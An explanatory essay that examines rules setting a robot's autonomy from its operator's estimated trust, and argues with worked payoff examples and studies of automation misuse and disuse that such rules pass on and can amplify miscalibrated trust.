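# How Gating Robot Autonomy on Operator Trust Amplifies Miscalibrated Trust

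## What does it mean to let an operator's trust set a robot's autonomy?

A trust gate is a rule that raises or lowers a robot's autonomy according to how much its operator trusts it. The robot does more without asking when estimated trust is high, and the operator decides or steers when it is low. Researchers have worked on such rules for at least a decade. Saeidi and Wang (2015), in *Trust and self-confidence based autonomy allocation for robotic systems*, proposed dividing control between a person and a robot according to trust and self-confidence. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, want robots in search teams to change their level of autonomy during a mission as trust and circumstances change.

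Such a rule relies on the operator's opinion of the robot, which can be wrong. An operator who overestimates the robot gives it too much freedom, while one who underestimates it ends up doing work the robot could have done. It is not obvious whether this is a serious fault or an acceptable tradeoff for smoother teamwork, since in some experiments teams with a trust gate outperform teams without one.

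### A remote operator and a search robot

In supervisory control, a person directs a machine through a computer, which works out the details. The supervisor does a little steering by hand, but mostly plans the job, instructs the computer, monitors what it does, intervenes when something goes wrong, and learns from the result.

Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021), in *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, built a typical case in simulation. Twenty people each drove a mobile robot through a disaster site of about 576 square metres to reach a victim, and then drove it back. They could see only a camera picture and a map. In teleoperation mode, the operator steered with a joypad. In the other mode, the operator clicked on a point on the map, and the robot planned a path and drove there. The researchers disrupted each mode for 30 seconds. False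 laser scanner readings impaired the robot's navigation, and at a separate time the operator had to solve puzzles about rotated shapes, which impaired the steering. Neither mode was better throughout, so a person or a program had to decide when to switch.

Those two modes are points on a longer range. A robot's level of autonomy is how much it may do without the operator's command or consent, and it runs from teleoperation, where a person commands every movement, to full autonomy. *Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults* describes two arrangements in between. In one, the robot suggests an action and waits until the user agrees. In the other, it announces an action and carries it out unless the user objects. Waiting for consent keeps the user informed and in control but requires more communication. Acting unless the user objects requires less, but the user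 may feel overruled.

A higher level of autonomy mainly saves human attention. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* points out that a teleoperated robot occupies its operator for the whole task, whereas a delivery robot needs orders only at intervals.

### Trust, reliance and capability

The usual definition of trust in this field comes from *Trust in automation* (2004), a review by Lee and See. Trust is the attitude that an agent, here a robot, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation marked by uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of leaving a task to the robot. Capability is how well the robot actually performs a given task in given conditions. A success rate, c, can measure capability, so a robot that completes 75 of 100 attempts at a task has c = 0.75 for it.

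Trust is in the operator's head, reliance is something the operator does, and capability is a fact about the machine. People don't usually separate the three in ordinary talk, because they tend to rely on what they trust and to trust what works. But each can change without the others. When noise enters the laser scanner, the search robot's capability drops at once, and the operator's trust may not change until the robot hits something. When the puzzles appear, the operator may rely on the robot more without trusting it more, handing over the driving simply because doing both jobs is too much.

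Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance on automation but does not fully determine it. They borrowed a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload, the operator's confidence in their own skill, and time also affect whether the operator relies on the automation. For example, an operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on.

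In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) studied a robot that collects objects from grocery shelves. They fixed its success rate at 97 per cent for easy objects and 75 per cent for objects behind obstacles. A person watched and could intervene before any attempt. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the behaviour of 33 participants, treating trust as a hidden state that was either high or low. For objects behind obstacles, operators let the robot go ahead 94 per cent of the time when trust was high and 43 per cent when it was low. For easy objects, they let it go ahead at least 97 per cent of the time in either state, so their reliance on the robot for those objects revealed almost nothing about their trust.

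### The gate as a function

No instrument reads an attitude directly, so a trust gate works on an estimate. *Tele-Traversability* (2026), a review of ground robots that people drive from a distance, recommends treating trust as a hidden state that changes over time and not only as a survey score. Estimates come from three kinds of evidence:

- Ratings: operators answer questions such as how far they trust the automation, on a numbered scale.
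- Behaviour: software records how often operators override the robot, query it or hand it a task.
- Physiology: sensors record heart rate, skin conductance, brain activity or eye movements, and a model relates the signals to trust.

All three have practical problems. Ratings depend on the setting in which people give them, and Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, add that it remains uncertain how far a disposition to trust affects behaviour. Webb and Hunt exclude pop-up questionnaires from real missions because they would be unwelcome, and doubt that a team assembled in an emergency would have body sensors. That leaves mostly behaviour in the field, which again makes trust hard to distinguish from reliance. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, observe that researchers treat well-matched trust and appropriate reliance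 as different concepts but measure them in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often people follow a machine's advice.

Let T be the operator's trust and T̂ the estimate of it, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and let a be the robot's level of autonomy, from 0 (teleoperation) to 1 (full autonomy). A trust gate is a function a = g(T̂) that never decreases as T̂ increases. Two forms are common.

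In the proportional form, a = k × T̂ for some constant k, so autonomy rises steadily with trust. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling*, define a robot's level of autonomy as the probability that it keeps to its own plan when an order contradicts it. In their simulated rescue task, for example, a robot may detect a gas leak while its operator is ordering it to another building. The robot overrides nine in ten such orders at a = 0.9 and one in ten at a = 0.1. Li and Zhang estimate trust from the stream of commands alone, because there may be nothing else to observe when the operator is remote.

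In the threshold form, the robot acts alone (a = 1) if T̂ is above a set value θ, and otherwise waits for the operator or asks for help. The shelf-picking robot follows this kind of rule on hard objects, acting alone only when the estimated probability that the operator's trust is high exceeds about 0.73. On easy objects, it always acts alone, regardless of the operator's trust.

Capability does not appear in g. A designer can account for it beforehand, as Mangalindan and colleagues did when they computed the threshold for a robot with known success rates. During operation, however, a changes only when T̂ changes. If c falls and the operator does not notice, the gate stays where it was.

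Several other schemes resemble a trust gate. In the search experiment of Chiou and colleagues, half the operators switched modes by hand, with a button on the joypad. Their trust no doubt influenced them, but so did the map, the puzzles and whatever else they could see. A trust gate takes the decision away from the operator and bases it on an estimate of the operator's trust. For the other half, software could also switch modes, but it did so by comparing the robot's actual motion with the motion a navigation planner expected, so it responded to the robot's performance and did not use the operator's trust.

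*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) comes closer to letting trust set autonomy. Its method transfers control according to how likely the human is to override the machine, as estimated from past interventions. The paper presents this estimate as a prediction of behaviour, not a measure of trust, but a gate that infers trust from interventions may work in almost the same way.

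Webb and Hunt propose that each robot separately model how far its teammates trust it ("trust-in") and how far it should trust them ("trust-out"). Using trust-out, a robot might watch a teammate more closely after that person breaks a regulation, for example. A trust gate depends only on the operator's trust in the robot, which trust-in covers.

### Why designers let trust decide

The main reason is interruptions. An operator who distrusts a robot will cut in, and an attempt that the operator cuts short is worth little. The shelf-picking experiment put numbers on this. The team earned 3 points when the robot succeeded alone, 1 point when it asked for help, nothing when the operator cut in, and minus 4 when the robot failed. On a hard object an uninterrupted attempt is therefore worth, on average:

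0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points

That beats the single point for asking, but only if the operator lets the attempt go ahead. An operator with high trust does so 94 per cent of the time, which makes trying worth about 1.18 points. When trust is low, the figure falls to 43 per cent and the value to about 0.54, so the robot does better to ask. Trying and asking are worth the same when the chance of an uninterrupted attempt is 0.8, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.73 that trust is high. The policy that Mangalindan and colleagues computed also takes later trials into account, but its threshold is almost the same as the one from this one-step calculation.

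The robot succeeds 75 per cent of the time whether or not the operator trusts it, so the trust estimate predicts the operator's next move but not the robot's success.

Workload is a second consideration, particularly when one person is in charge of several robots. Li and Zhang argue that constant instruction takes effort from the operator and makes the robots slow and dependent, especially when messages arrive late. A robot that does more on its own as trust grows should need fewer commands.

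Designers also want to avoid unwelcome surprises. A robot that refuses an order because it has found a gas leak may be right, but an operator who does not yet trust it could easily take the refusal for a malfunction. This is why Li and Zhang want autonomy to stay in line with trust. The damage from a bad surprise can last. After researchers in an earlier experiment, described by Webb and Hunt, deliberately cut communication between participants and their robots for a time, one participant said, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust."

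Webb and Hunt also consider responsibility. They propose that a mission plan require less autonomy when trust is low and the moral stakes are high, as with an unreliable drone near civilians. The plan might permit full autonomy when trust is high and the stakes are low, as with a slow rover mapping an empty building. Both examples are persuasive, but the drone is an easy case because distrust of it is warranted. The rule is harder to defend when a nervous operator distrusts a reliable drone, or when an operator trusts an unreliable one because they have not yet seen it fail.

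The designers know that trust can be too low or too high. Li and Zhang warn that simply matching autonomy to low trust can lead to disuse and micromanagement, so their robots also explain themselves and try to repair trust. Webb and Hunt allow for warnings that lower excessive trust. These additions try to correct the operator's trust, but they don't change how that trust sets the robot's autonomy.

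### The argument against the gate

The case against letting trust set autonomy has five premises and a conclusion.

1. A trust gate sets the robot's level of autonomy by the operator's estimated trust, so that more trust brings more autonomy.
2. The level of autonomy that suits a task depends on the robot's capability at that task in the conditions of the moment.
3. Operators' trust often differs from capability. It can be too high or too low overall, it can fail to separate what the robot does well from what it does badly, and it can lag behind a change.
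4. The gate has no independent check on capability, so it acts on the operator's error as if it were information. Overtrust then produces misuse (reliance where the robot should not be working alone), and distrust produces disuse (rejection of a robot that would have done the job well).
5. The level of autonomy affects how much of the robot's work the operator sees, and with it the evidence that could correct the operator's trust. A gate can therefore preserve the error that set it.

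When an operator's trust sets a robot's autonomy, errors in that trust carry over into how control is divided between them. This arrangement amplifies the effect of those errors wherever the feedback between trust and autonomy fails to correct them.

The first four premises support only the weaker half of the conclusion, that errors pass through. The claim that errors are amplified depends on the feedback, which could also reduce them. A robot with too much freedom will fail, and an operator who sees the failures may trust it less.

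Defenders of gating autonomy on trust would do best to challenge the second premise. In the grocery-shelf case, the best choice depended on both the robot's success rate and whether the operator would interrupt, and trust predicted interruptions well. If interruptions are disruptive enough, a designer may still do better to let the robot ask for help, even knowing that the operator's distrust is mistaken.

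## How does the rule turn overtrust into misuse and distrust into disuse?

Even without a gate, people can rely on automation too much or too little. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance misuse and underreliance disuse. Misuse can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions, and false alarms often cause disuse. They also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a job without due regard for how this will affect human performance. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

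A trust gate does not fit neatly into Parasuraman and Riley's scheme, in which use is voluntary because the operator switches the automation on or off. A gate does the switching, so an operator who overtrusts a robot can end up misusing it without ever deciding to rely on it. Some of the responsibility then belongs to the designer who chose the rule, which brings the case close to what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse.

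### Two accidents and some paper mills

In one of two accidents that Lee and See use to illustrate misuse, the pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. Lee and See give no date or place, so it is hard to judge how much trust contributed to the crash. Such accidents rarely have a single cause. After an Airbus A330 crashed at Toulouse in June 1994 during an autopilot test, for instance, people asked what the pilots had been doing and, according to *The A330 Flight-Test Accident in Toulouse*, whether the cockpit interface had helped or hindered them.

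The other accident, the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, is much better documented. The ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995. Within an hour, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose, and the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and compass heading alone. The autopilot could not detect the change, so it stopped correcting for wind and current. The ship ran aground near Nantucket the next evening, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the official US accident report, found that the crew had missed the error for more than 34 hours (Lee and See give 24).

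The officers kept plotting the ship's position every hour, but they took it from the faulty receiver and overlooked the small "DR" on its display. They also relied on an alarm that compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own estimate. Both positions now came from the same speed and compass data, so they agreed and the alarm stayed silent. A separate radio navigation system on the bridge showed the right position at the site of the grounding, and regularly comparing the GPS position with it would have exposed the error.

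The National Transportation Safety Board included the officers' overreliance on automation in the probable cause, along with poor training, deficiencies in the bridge system's design and one officer's failure to act on several warning signs. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* objects that this finding dwells on automation and nearly ignores basic watchkeeping. Nobody had reset the depth alarm from 0 to 3 metres after leaving port, for example, and at 3 metres it would have sounded before the ship grounded. The objection is fair, but trust could still have contributed, since officers who doubted the GPS would have had more reason to attend to the other instruments.

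A trust gate would not have saved the ship. The officers left the autopilot alone for 34 hours, so software that estimates trust by counting overrides would have rated their trust as high, and the gate would have kept the autopilot engaged.

Some operators in paper mills rejected the automated controllers and so gave up much of their benefit. Lee and See take this example of disuse from the fieldwork of Shoshana Zuboff, who visited three pulp mills, according to *I wouldn't bank on IT* (1988), Management Today's review of her book. One operator Zuboff interviewed used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of the fire, and felt uneasy away from them. The distrust is understandable, because computerisation had removed the evidence the operator used to tell whether the process was running well. Disuse of this kind rarely causes a wreck, so no official body investigates it. Accident records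 therefore probably make misuse look like the larger problem, whether or not it is.

### What each error costs

In *A Framework of Automation Use*, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) define misuse as relying on an aid when ignoring it had the better expected outcome, and disuse as ignoring an aid when relying on it had the better one. An accident therefore doesn't show that relying on the robot was misuse, because a good robot can still fail.

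A small example shows how a gate produces both. Suppose a robot's success is worth 1 point and a failure that nobody notices costs 3. Manual work is worth 0, and so is a failure that the operator catches in time. If nobody monitors a robot with capability c, each task it does alone is worth on average:

c − 3 × (1 − c) = 4c − 3 points

This is positive only when c is above 0.75, so the designer sets the gate's threshold at 0.75. The gate compares this threshold with the operator's trust, which here means the success rate the operator expects. Dzindolet and colleagues describe one model that defines trust this way, as the perceived probability that the system will work. To exclude measurement error, we also assume that the software estimates trust perfectly.

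| Capability | Trust | Gate | Average result per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | shut | 0, the best available |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | open | loses 0.6 (misuse) |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | open | gains 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.6 | shut | forgoes 0.8 (disuse) |

An error in trust matters only if it crosses the gate's threshold. Trust of 0.74 in a robot with c = 0.6 is too high by 0.14, but the gate stays shut, so the error has no effect.

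A proportional gate does worse, because the rule itself causes losses even when the operator's trust is accurate. Under this gate, the robot acts alone on a share of tasks equal to the operator's trust. If trust is correctly set at 0.6, the robot acts alone on 60 per cent of tasks when it should act alone on none, and the team loses 0.36 points per task.

Monitoring changes the figures a good deal. If the operator catches a share m of the failures, a task is worth:

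c − 3 × (1 − m) × (1 − c)

Catching half the failures reduces the loss at c = 0.6 from 0.6 points per task to zero and lowers the break-even capability from 0.75 to 0.6. A threshold of 0.75 is therefore right only for a robot that nobody watches. With half the failures caught, that threshold would exclude a robot with c = 0.7 that would have earned 0.25 points per task.

### Three ways to amplify an error

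So far the gate has only passed errors on. To say that it amplifies them can mean any of the following:

- Control follows trust more closely than it did when the operator made the decision.
- Overtrust raises the robot's autonomy and lowers the operator's monitoring together, so that the two effects multiply.
- The present allocation of control changes what the operator sees of the robot, and with it the operator's later trust.

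The claim about later trust depends on how trust changes with experience. The claims about closeness and monitoring apply even to a single task.

Decent evidence links trust to monitoring. Lee and See report that operators may check highly trusted automation less often. Monitoring also depends on the operator's other tasks. People whose only job was to monitor a system caught almost all its failures, whereas people with several tasks and a highly reliable system, including experienced pilots, caught fewer. Checking less is not always a mistake, since checking takes time and a reliable machine needs less of it. But in a 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, against 18.7 per cent for those who scored low. A trusting disposition therefore does not necessarily make someone a careless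 supervisor. The argument depends on a narrower link, between trust in this particular robot and how closely the operator watches it.

If that link exists, errors can grow quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that operators catch a share of failures equal to 1 − T, so they catch 40 per cent at trust 0.6 and 10 per cent at trust 0.9. Under the proportional gate, the robot with c = 0.6 acts alone on 60 per cent of tasks at trust 0.6 and loses 0.12 points on each, or about 0.07 points per task overall. At trust 0.9, it acts alone on 90 per cent and loses 0.48 points on each, or about 0.43 overall, so a 50 per cent rise in trust makes the overall loss about six times as large.

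Under the same assumption, a threshold gate can make the wrong choice for both wary and confident operators. If a robot has c = 0.7, a wary operator (trust 0.3) would catch 70 per cent of its failures, which makes the robot worth 0.43 points per task. A confident operator (trust 0.9) would catch 10 per cent, and the robot would lose 0.11 points per task. The gate keeps the robot idle under the wary operator and lets it act under the confident one.

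This example may make the gate look worse than it would be in practice. It ignores the attention a wary operator uses, although saving attention is a main reason for having autonomy. It also ignores interruptions, which were a drawback of wary operators in the shelf-picking experiment. Finally, it assumes that m = 1 − T, but nobody has measured a relation that simple.

### How closely does reliance follow trust without a gate?

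A gate can strengthen the link between trust and control only if trust did not already fully determine control. Besides trust, Lee and See list workload, self-confidence, perceived risk, and the effort of engaging the automation among the influences on reliance. Lee and Moray's experiments in the 1990s led to a popular hypothesis that people use the automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and do the job themselves otherwise.

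*A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics* (Williams, Yuh and Jain, 2023) tested this on 340 people recruited online. Each played ten rounds of a game in which they used a mouse to steer a penguin around six obstacles. Before each round, they chose whether to switch on an "automation assistant", which only scaled their mouse movements up or down. Whether this helped depended on how well they already steered. After each round, they rated their trust and their self-confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers then fitted a model in which trust and self-confidence are hidden states, each either high or low, that change with the player's results and the assistant's setting.

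Trust affected reliance mainly among players with high self-confidence, who switched the assistant on about 10 per cent of the time when trust was low and 89 per cent when it was high. Players with low self-confidence used it about half the time either way. This contradicts the popular hypothesis that people who doubt themselves and trust the machine will use it. The model also predicted individual choices better than the difference between trust and self-confidence did, scoring 0.72 against 0.58 on a common accuracy measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

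In the model, 61 per cent of players started in the low self-confidence state, so a move from low to high trust would raise reliance by about 30 percentage points on average across all players. In the shelf-picking experiment, the corresponding change for hard objects was 51 points. Under a threshold gate, if high trust means trust above the threshold, the same move takes the robot from never acting alone to always acting alone, a change of 100 points. By these rough estimates, a gate makes control depend on trust two or three times as strongly as people's own choices do. The difference is smaller if the operator can still stop the robot.

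The finding about low self-confidence deserves some caution. The players' own ratings show a more ordinary pattern: people who reported high trust relied on the assistant more, and low self-confidence made people with low trust somewhat readier to use it. The model's hidden trust states matched those ratings only moderately, with an accuracy score of 0.69, so some of the apparently random reliance may come from the model misjudging trust. Williams and colleagues also note that their conclusions are specific to this game. Players steered a penguin, which carries little risk, and the assistant never took control away from them.

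*When To Seek Help* (2024) concerns robots that ask for assistance according to their supervisor's trust. In its survey, reported reliance rose gradually with reported trust, but it varied more among people with lower trust. Some people with modest trust would still let the robot work, perhaps for good reasons. A threshold gate treats these people all alike, so the answers suggest that it departs most from ordinary behaviour when trust is lower.

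### Do the other influences dampen errors or add their own?

Loosening the link between trust and reliance helps only people whose trust is miscalibrated, because it reduces the gains from good judgement by the same proportion as the losses from errors. Someone who uses the robot half the time, whatever they think of it, loses 0.3 points per task instead of 0.6 if they overtrust a robot with c = 0.6, but gains 0.4 instead of 0.8 if they rightly trust one with c = 0.95.

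Perceived risk is more useful because it responds to the severity of a failure, which trust leaves out. If the penalty for an unnoticed failure rose from 3 points to 9, the robot would need a capability above 0.9 to be worth using. An operator with accurate trust of 0.85 might see the danger and take over, but a gate with its threshold still at 0.75 would let the robot continue, losing an average of 0.5 points per task.

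Handing a task to a distrusted robot may be sensible when the operator is too overloaded to do it well, but an overloaded operator is also less likely to notice when the robot fails.

Self-confidence often causes further errors. Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments in which students looked for camouflaged soldiers in about 200 photographs and saw a computer's answer only after giving their own. The students then chose whether their own answers or the computer's would determine a reward. Of those who had learned that the computer was far more accurate, 81 per cent still chose their own. In a related study, 67 per cent ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had. Nearly a quarter of participants in one of the experiments explained their choice by saying they trusted the aid less than themselves, but many gave other reasons.

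The order of events also mattered. When students saw the computer's verdict before answering, they leaned towards misuse. They were wrong 27 per cent of the time when the aid was wrong and 13 per cent when it was right, and this pattern held whether the aid's accuracy was 60, 75 or 90 per cent. The comparison is across separate studies, and following one verdict is a different choice from handing over a whole set. Still, it suggests that the way people receive a machine's advice can lead them towards misuse or disuse.

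Critics of the gate have to consider the alternative, which is often an operator's unaided choice, and that choice can be poor for reasons unrelated to trust. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists among the causes a failure to realise that there is a choice between manual and automatic control, and inaccurate estimates of the value of each. A gate removes the first cause because it applies its rule at every task, but it does not correct inaccurate estimates.

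A gate also can't always separate trust from the other influences on reliance. *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024), a study with a robot arm, calls for a measure of trust separate from reliance. A gate that infers trust from behaviour has no such measure. If an operator stops intervening because they are busy, the software will estimate higher trust and give the robot more autonomy when the operator has less time to watch it.

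### When following trust beats a fixed rule

Defenders of the gate can accept all this and still argue that it beats the simplest alternatives. If nobody can measure capability during the mission, those alternatives are to always let the robot act alone or never let it. Gating on trust can improve on both, even when trust is inaccurate, as long as trust carries enough information about capability.

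The example makes "enough" precise. Suppose the robot is good (c = 0.95) in a share p of situations and poor (c = 0.6) in the rest, and that nobody monitors it. Let h be the chance that trust opens the gate when the robot is good, and f the chance that it does so when the robot is poor. The average result per task is then:

- gate: 0.8 × p × h − 0.6 × (1 − p) × f
- always alone: 0.8 × p − 0.6 × (1 − p)
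- never alone: 0

Suppose good and poor situations are equally common, and always letting the robot act alone earns 0.1 points per task. If an operator's trust opens the gate in 80 per cent of good situations and 40 per cent of poor ones, gating earns 0.2 points, twice as much, even though the operator is often wrong. If those rates are 60 and 50 per cent, gating earns only 0.09 points. That operator's trust still carries some information about the robot, but too little to make gating better than always letting the robot act alone.

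Whether the gate helps also depends on how often the robot performs well. With an operator who trusts the robot in 80 per cent of good situations and 40 per cent of bad ones, the gate beats both full autonomy and fully manual work only when the robot is good in roughly 27 to 69 per cent of situations. If the robot is good in 90 per cent, always letting it act alone earns 0.66 points and the gate earns 0.55, because the operator's mistaken doubts lose more points than the correct ones save. If it is good in only 20 per cent, the gate loses points and manual work is better. Gating on trust helps most when the robot's capability varies a lot and the designer can't tell in advance where it will be poor.

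Whether real operators meet the condition has to be measured, and the penguin game gives a discouraging example. The model put 81 per cent of players in the high-trust state before they had used the assistant. Trust at that point cannot depend on whether the assistant is good or poor, so h and f are both 0.81. In the example with equally common situations, a gate would earn about 0.08 points, less than letting the robot act alone every time.

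Experience did not obviously correct this. Trust ratings were about 29 points higher on the 100-point scale when the assistant was on, but the number of collisions in a round had no clear effect on them. Collisions depend on the player's skill as well as the assistant's help, and people who already trusted the assistant were more likely to switch it on, so these results don't prove that players ignored the evidence. Still, a designer who gated autonomy on those ratings would mostly learn whether the player had chosen to use the assistant.

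Some gates meet the condition because of how they estimate trust. According to Williams and colleagues, Saeidi and Wang's scheme calculates the difference between trust and self-confidence from the measured performance of the robot and the human, so the estimate contains information about capability. But the operator's actual opinion then has little effect on the result, and a designer with those data could use them to set the robot's autonomy directly.

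## Can trust be right on average and still misallocate control?

An operator's trust can match a robot's average performance exactly and still cause a gate to make the wrong decision on half the robot's tasks. Measuring only the level of trust misses these errors, so Lee and See distinguish four properties of trust: calibration, resolution, functional specificity and temporal specificity.

### Trust plotted against capability

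Lee and See plot the operator's trust against the automation's capability. On the diagonal, trust equals capability. Overtrust lies above the diagonal and distrust below it. Calibration is how closely trust matches capability, so a well-calibrated operator's trust lies near the diagonal.

Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. When resolution is good, trust varies as widely as capability does. Even a large change in capability barely changes the operator's trust if resolution is poor. For example, an operator whose trust stays near 0.75 whatever the robot does is well calibrated only for a robot with c = 0.75.

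Functional specificity is how far an operator's trust distinguishes between the robot's functions and modes. If it is low, the operator has one opinion of the whole machine. Temporal specificity is how quickly trust follows changes in the robot's capability over time or between situations. If it is low, trust reflects only long-term changes. For example, an operator may be right to trust a robot that usually sees well, but still trust it just as much when the building fills with smoke. A gate would then leave the robot in charge until the operator's trust fell.

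A constant calibration error is the easiest of these faults for a gate's designer to fix. Suppose an operator always expects a success rate 0.1 too high. A gate with its threshold at 0.75 then opens for any robot with c above 0.65, including some that lose points. Raising the threshold to 0.85 fully corrects for this bias without changing the operator's expectations. But the designer must know the size of the bias, which requires a record of the robot's actual performance. Moving the threshold can't correct for trust that lacks specificity, because the gate receives the same number for tasks that need different decisions.

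### One opinion for two functions

Suppose a robot drives with c = 0.95 and grasps objects with c = 0.60, and does each equally often. An operator who has watched it carefully but doesn't distinguish between the two functions will trust it at 0.775, exactly its average success rate. With the threshold at 0.75, the gate opens for both functions. Driving earns 0.8 points per task and grasping loses 0.6, so the team earns 0.1 per task on average. If the operator's trust were calibrated to each function separately, the gate would leave driving to the robot and grasping to the operator, and the team would average 0.4.

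Open is the better setting for a single switch that covers both functions, since closed would score zero. The missing 0.3 points are lost because both functions share one switch. If the robot were slightly worse at grasping, with c = 0.50, the average would be 0.725 and the gate would close. The operator would then have to do all the driving, which the robot does almost perfectly. So an accurate overall opinion can produce misuse of the gripper or disuse of the wheels, depending on a small difference in the average.

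The average success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. If the next stage of a mission is four-fifths grasping, the original robot's average falls to 0.67. An operator who judged the robot on an even mix may still trust it at 0.775, in which case the gate stays open and the team loses 0.32 points per task.

Operators don't need to separate the functions perfectly, though. Suppose trust in each function lies a fraction s of the way from the robot's average to that function's own success rate, so that s = 0 means one opinion for everything and s = 1 means fully separate opinions. Trust in grasping is then:

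0.775 − 0.175 × s

This falls below 0.75 once s passes about 0.14, so even slight distrust of the gripper closes the gate for grasping. If the robot grasped with c = 0.70, the average would be 0.825 and s would have to pass 0.6. But misuse would then do less harm, losing 0.2 points per grasp.

Partial specificity may therefore be good enough in many cases, provided the software estimates trust in each function. A gate that uses one overall estimate discards any distinctions the operator makes between functions. The shelf-picking robot had a single trust state for the whole machine and could treat easy and hard objects differently only because its designers had modelled each kind separately.

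### Does a fault in one component spoil trust in the others?

Some of the best evidence for specific trust comes from Lee and Moray's experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants supervised three subsystems, each of which they could run by hand or leave to automation. One subsystem occasionally failed to carry out an action while the other two worked perfectly. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reports that trust in one subsystem could change without affecting trust in the others. Lee and See cite further work in which a fault in one controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently. With operators like these, a gate that tracked trust in each controller could restrict only the faulty one.

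Later experiments mostly suggest the opposite. Keller and Rice, in *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), tested whether people judge each aid separately or treat a set of aids as one system. According to *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016), participants flew a simulated drone while checking two gauges for errors. The automated aids were 100, 85 or 75 per cent reliable, and participants could accept or ignore their advice. An unreliable aid lowered trust in the reliable one beside it.

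The sample was small, and a bad aid was half the system, so it is not very surprising that people treated the two aids alike. But the effect also appeared in a later experiment with four gauges, where three of the aids were perfect, and in another with eight gauges, where a single aid was only 70 per cent reliable. In the eight-gauge experiment, false alarms spread distrust more than missed faults did.

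Rice and colleagues then looked for the effect in two online surveys. In one, 94 people imagined a flight, and some read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. In the other, 120 people imagined driving a rental car, and some read that the low-fuel light had come on when the tank was almost full. The failures also reduced trust in unrelated devices, including the autopilot and landing gear in the first survey and the cruise control and antilock brakes in the second.

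The surveys are weaker evidence of a mistake than the gauge experiments because the respondents knew nothing else about the other devices, and a broken warning light is some reason to suspect that a rental company neglects its cars. In the gauge experiments, participants could see the good aids perform well but still lost trust in them.

*Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) reports the closest case to a robot team, an experiment with 161 students and four simulated drones. The drones flew to targets on their own, and software labelled the vehicles there as enemy or friendly. The students could check a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds or accept the label without looking. For some students, one drone was right only 70 per cent of the time, while the other three were always right. Students who received no information about accuracy trusted all four drones about equally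 and checked them about equally often. Others, who learned each drone's accuracy beforehand and received feedback after every response, gave the less accurate drone lower trust ratings than the other three.

If a gate controlled these drones, the result of trusting them all equally would depend heavily on whether that trust was high or low. With the same payoffs as before, a perfect drone earns 1 point per task and a drone with c = 0.7 loses 0.2. If the operator trusts all four enough to open the gate, the team earns 0.7 points per task, close to the best possible 0.75. If the bad drone lowers trust in all four below the threshold, the team earns nothing. When only a small part of a system is faulty, the greater danger from system-wide trust is disuse of the good parts.

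Shaw's remedy weakens the case for gating autonomy on operator trust, because a designer who had accuracy figures for each drone could set its autonomy directly from them.

### Why the experiments disagree

Lopez and colleagues suggest that workload may explain part of the disagreement. The experiments that found system-wide trust often had time limits, a difficult main task or a second task, which left people little freedom in how they used the automation. Experience may also matter, since Lee and Moray's participants worked over several days and most of the other experiments were much shorter. Lee and See add that functional specificity depends on operators' goals and the information they receive. If workload is the main cause, that is a problem for trust gates, because busy operators are one of the main reasons for building them.

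Lopez and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 82 students adjusted the lights in four rooms of a simulated house, either by hand or by delegating the task to a voice assistant. For the first 12 trials, the automation worked perfectly in every room. For the next 48, it failed 40 per cent of the time in the living room and still worked perfectly elsewhere. Half the students heard one voice for the whole house, and the other half heard a different voice for each room. The students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 after each stage.

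| Group | Living room, before and after | Average of other rooms, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| One voice | 47, then 21 | 46, then 65 |
| Four voices | 45, then 24 | 45, then 42 |

With four voices, only the fall in trust in the living room was statistically significant, which Lopez and colleagues interpret as component-specific trust. With one voice, trust in the other rooms changed too, rising towards the 100 per cent that was warranted there. They interpret this as system-wide trust. They acknowledge that it could simply be better calibration, but prefer the system-wide reading because those rooms had not changed.

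For a gate, the remaining difference in trust between good and bad components matters more than the label. The one-voice group finished with a 44-point gap between the faulty room and the others, compared with only 18 points for the four-voice group. By Lee and See's definition, the one-voice group's trust had greater functional specificity. A threshold of 50 on the average ratings would have sorted the rooms correctly for the one-voice group but kept every room shut for the four-voice group. A threshold of 75 would have kept every room shut for both groups, although three of the four rooms worked perfectly.

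These students had an easy job and were confident they could do it by hand, so they had little reason to trust the automation much. Their use of it followed a simpler pattern than their ratings. Across both groups, they used it less in the living room after the failures began and more in the other rooms, and the number of voices made no significant difference.

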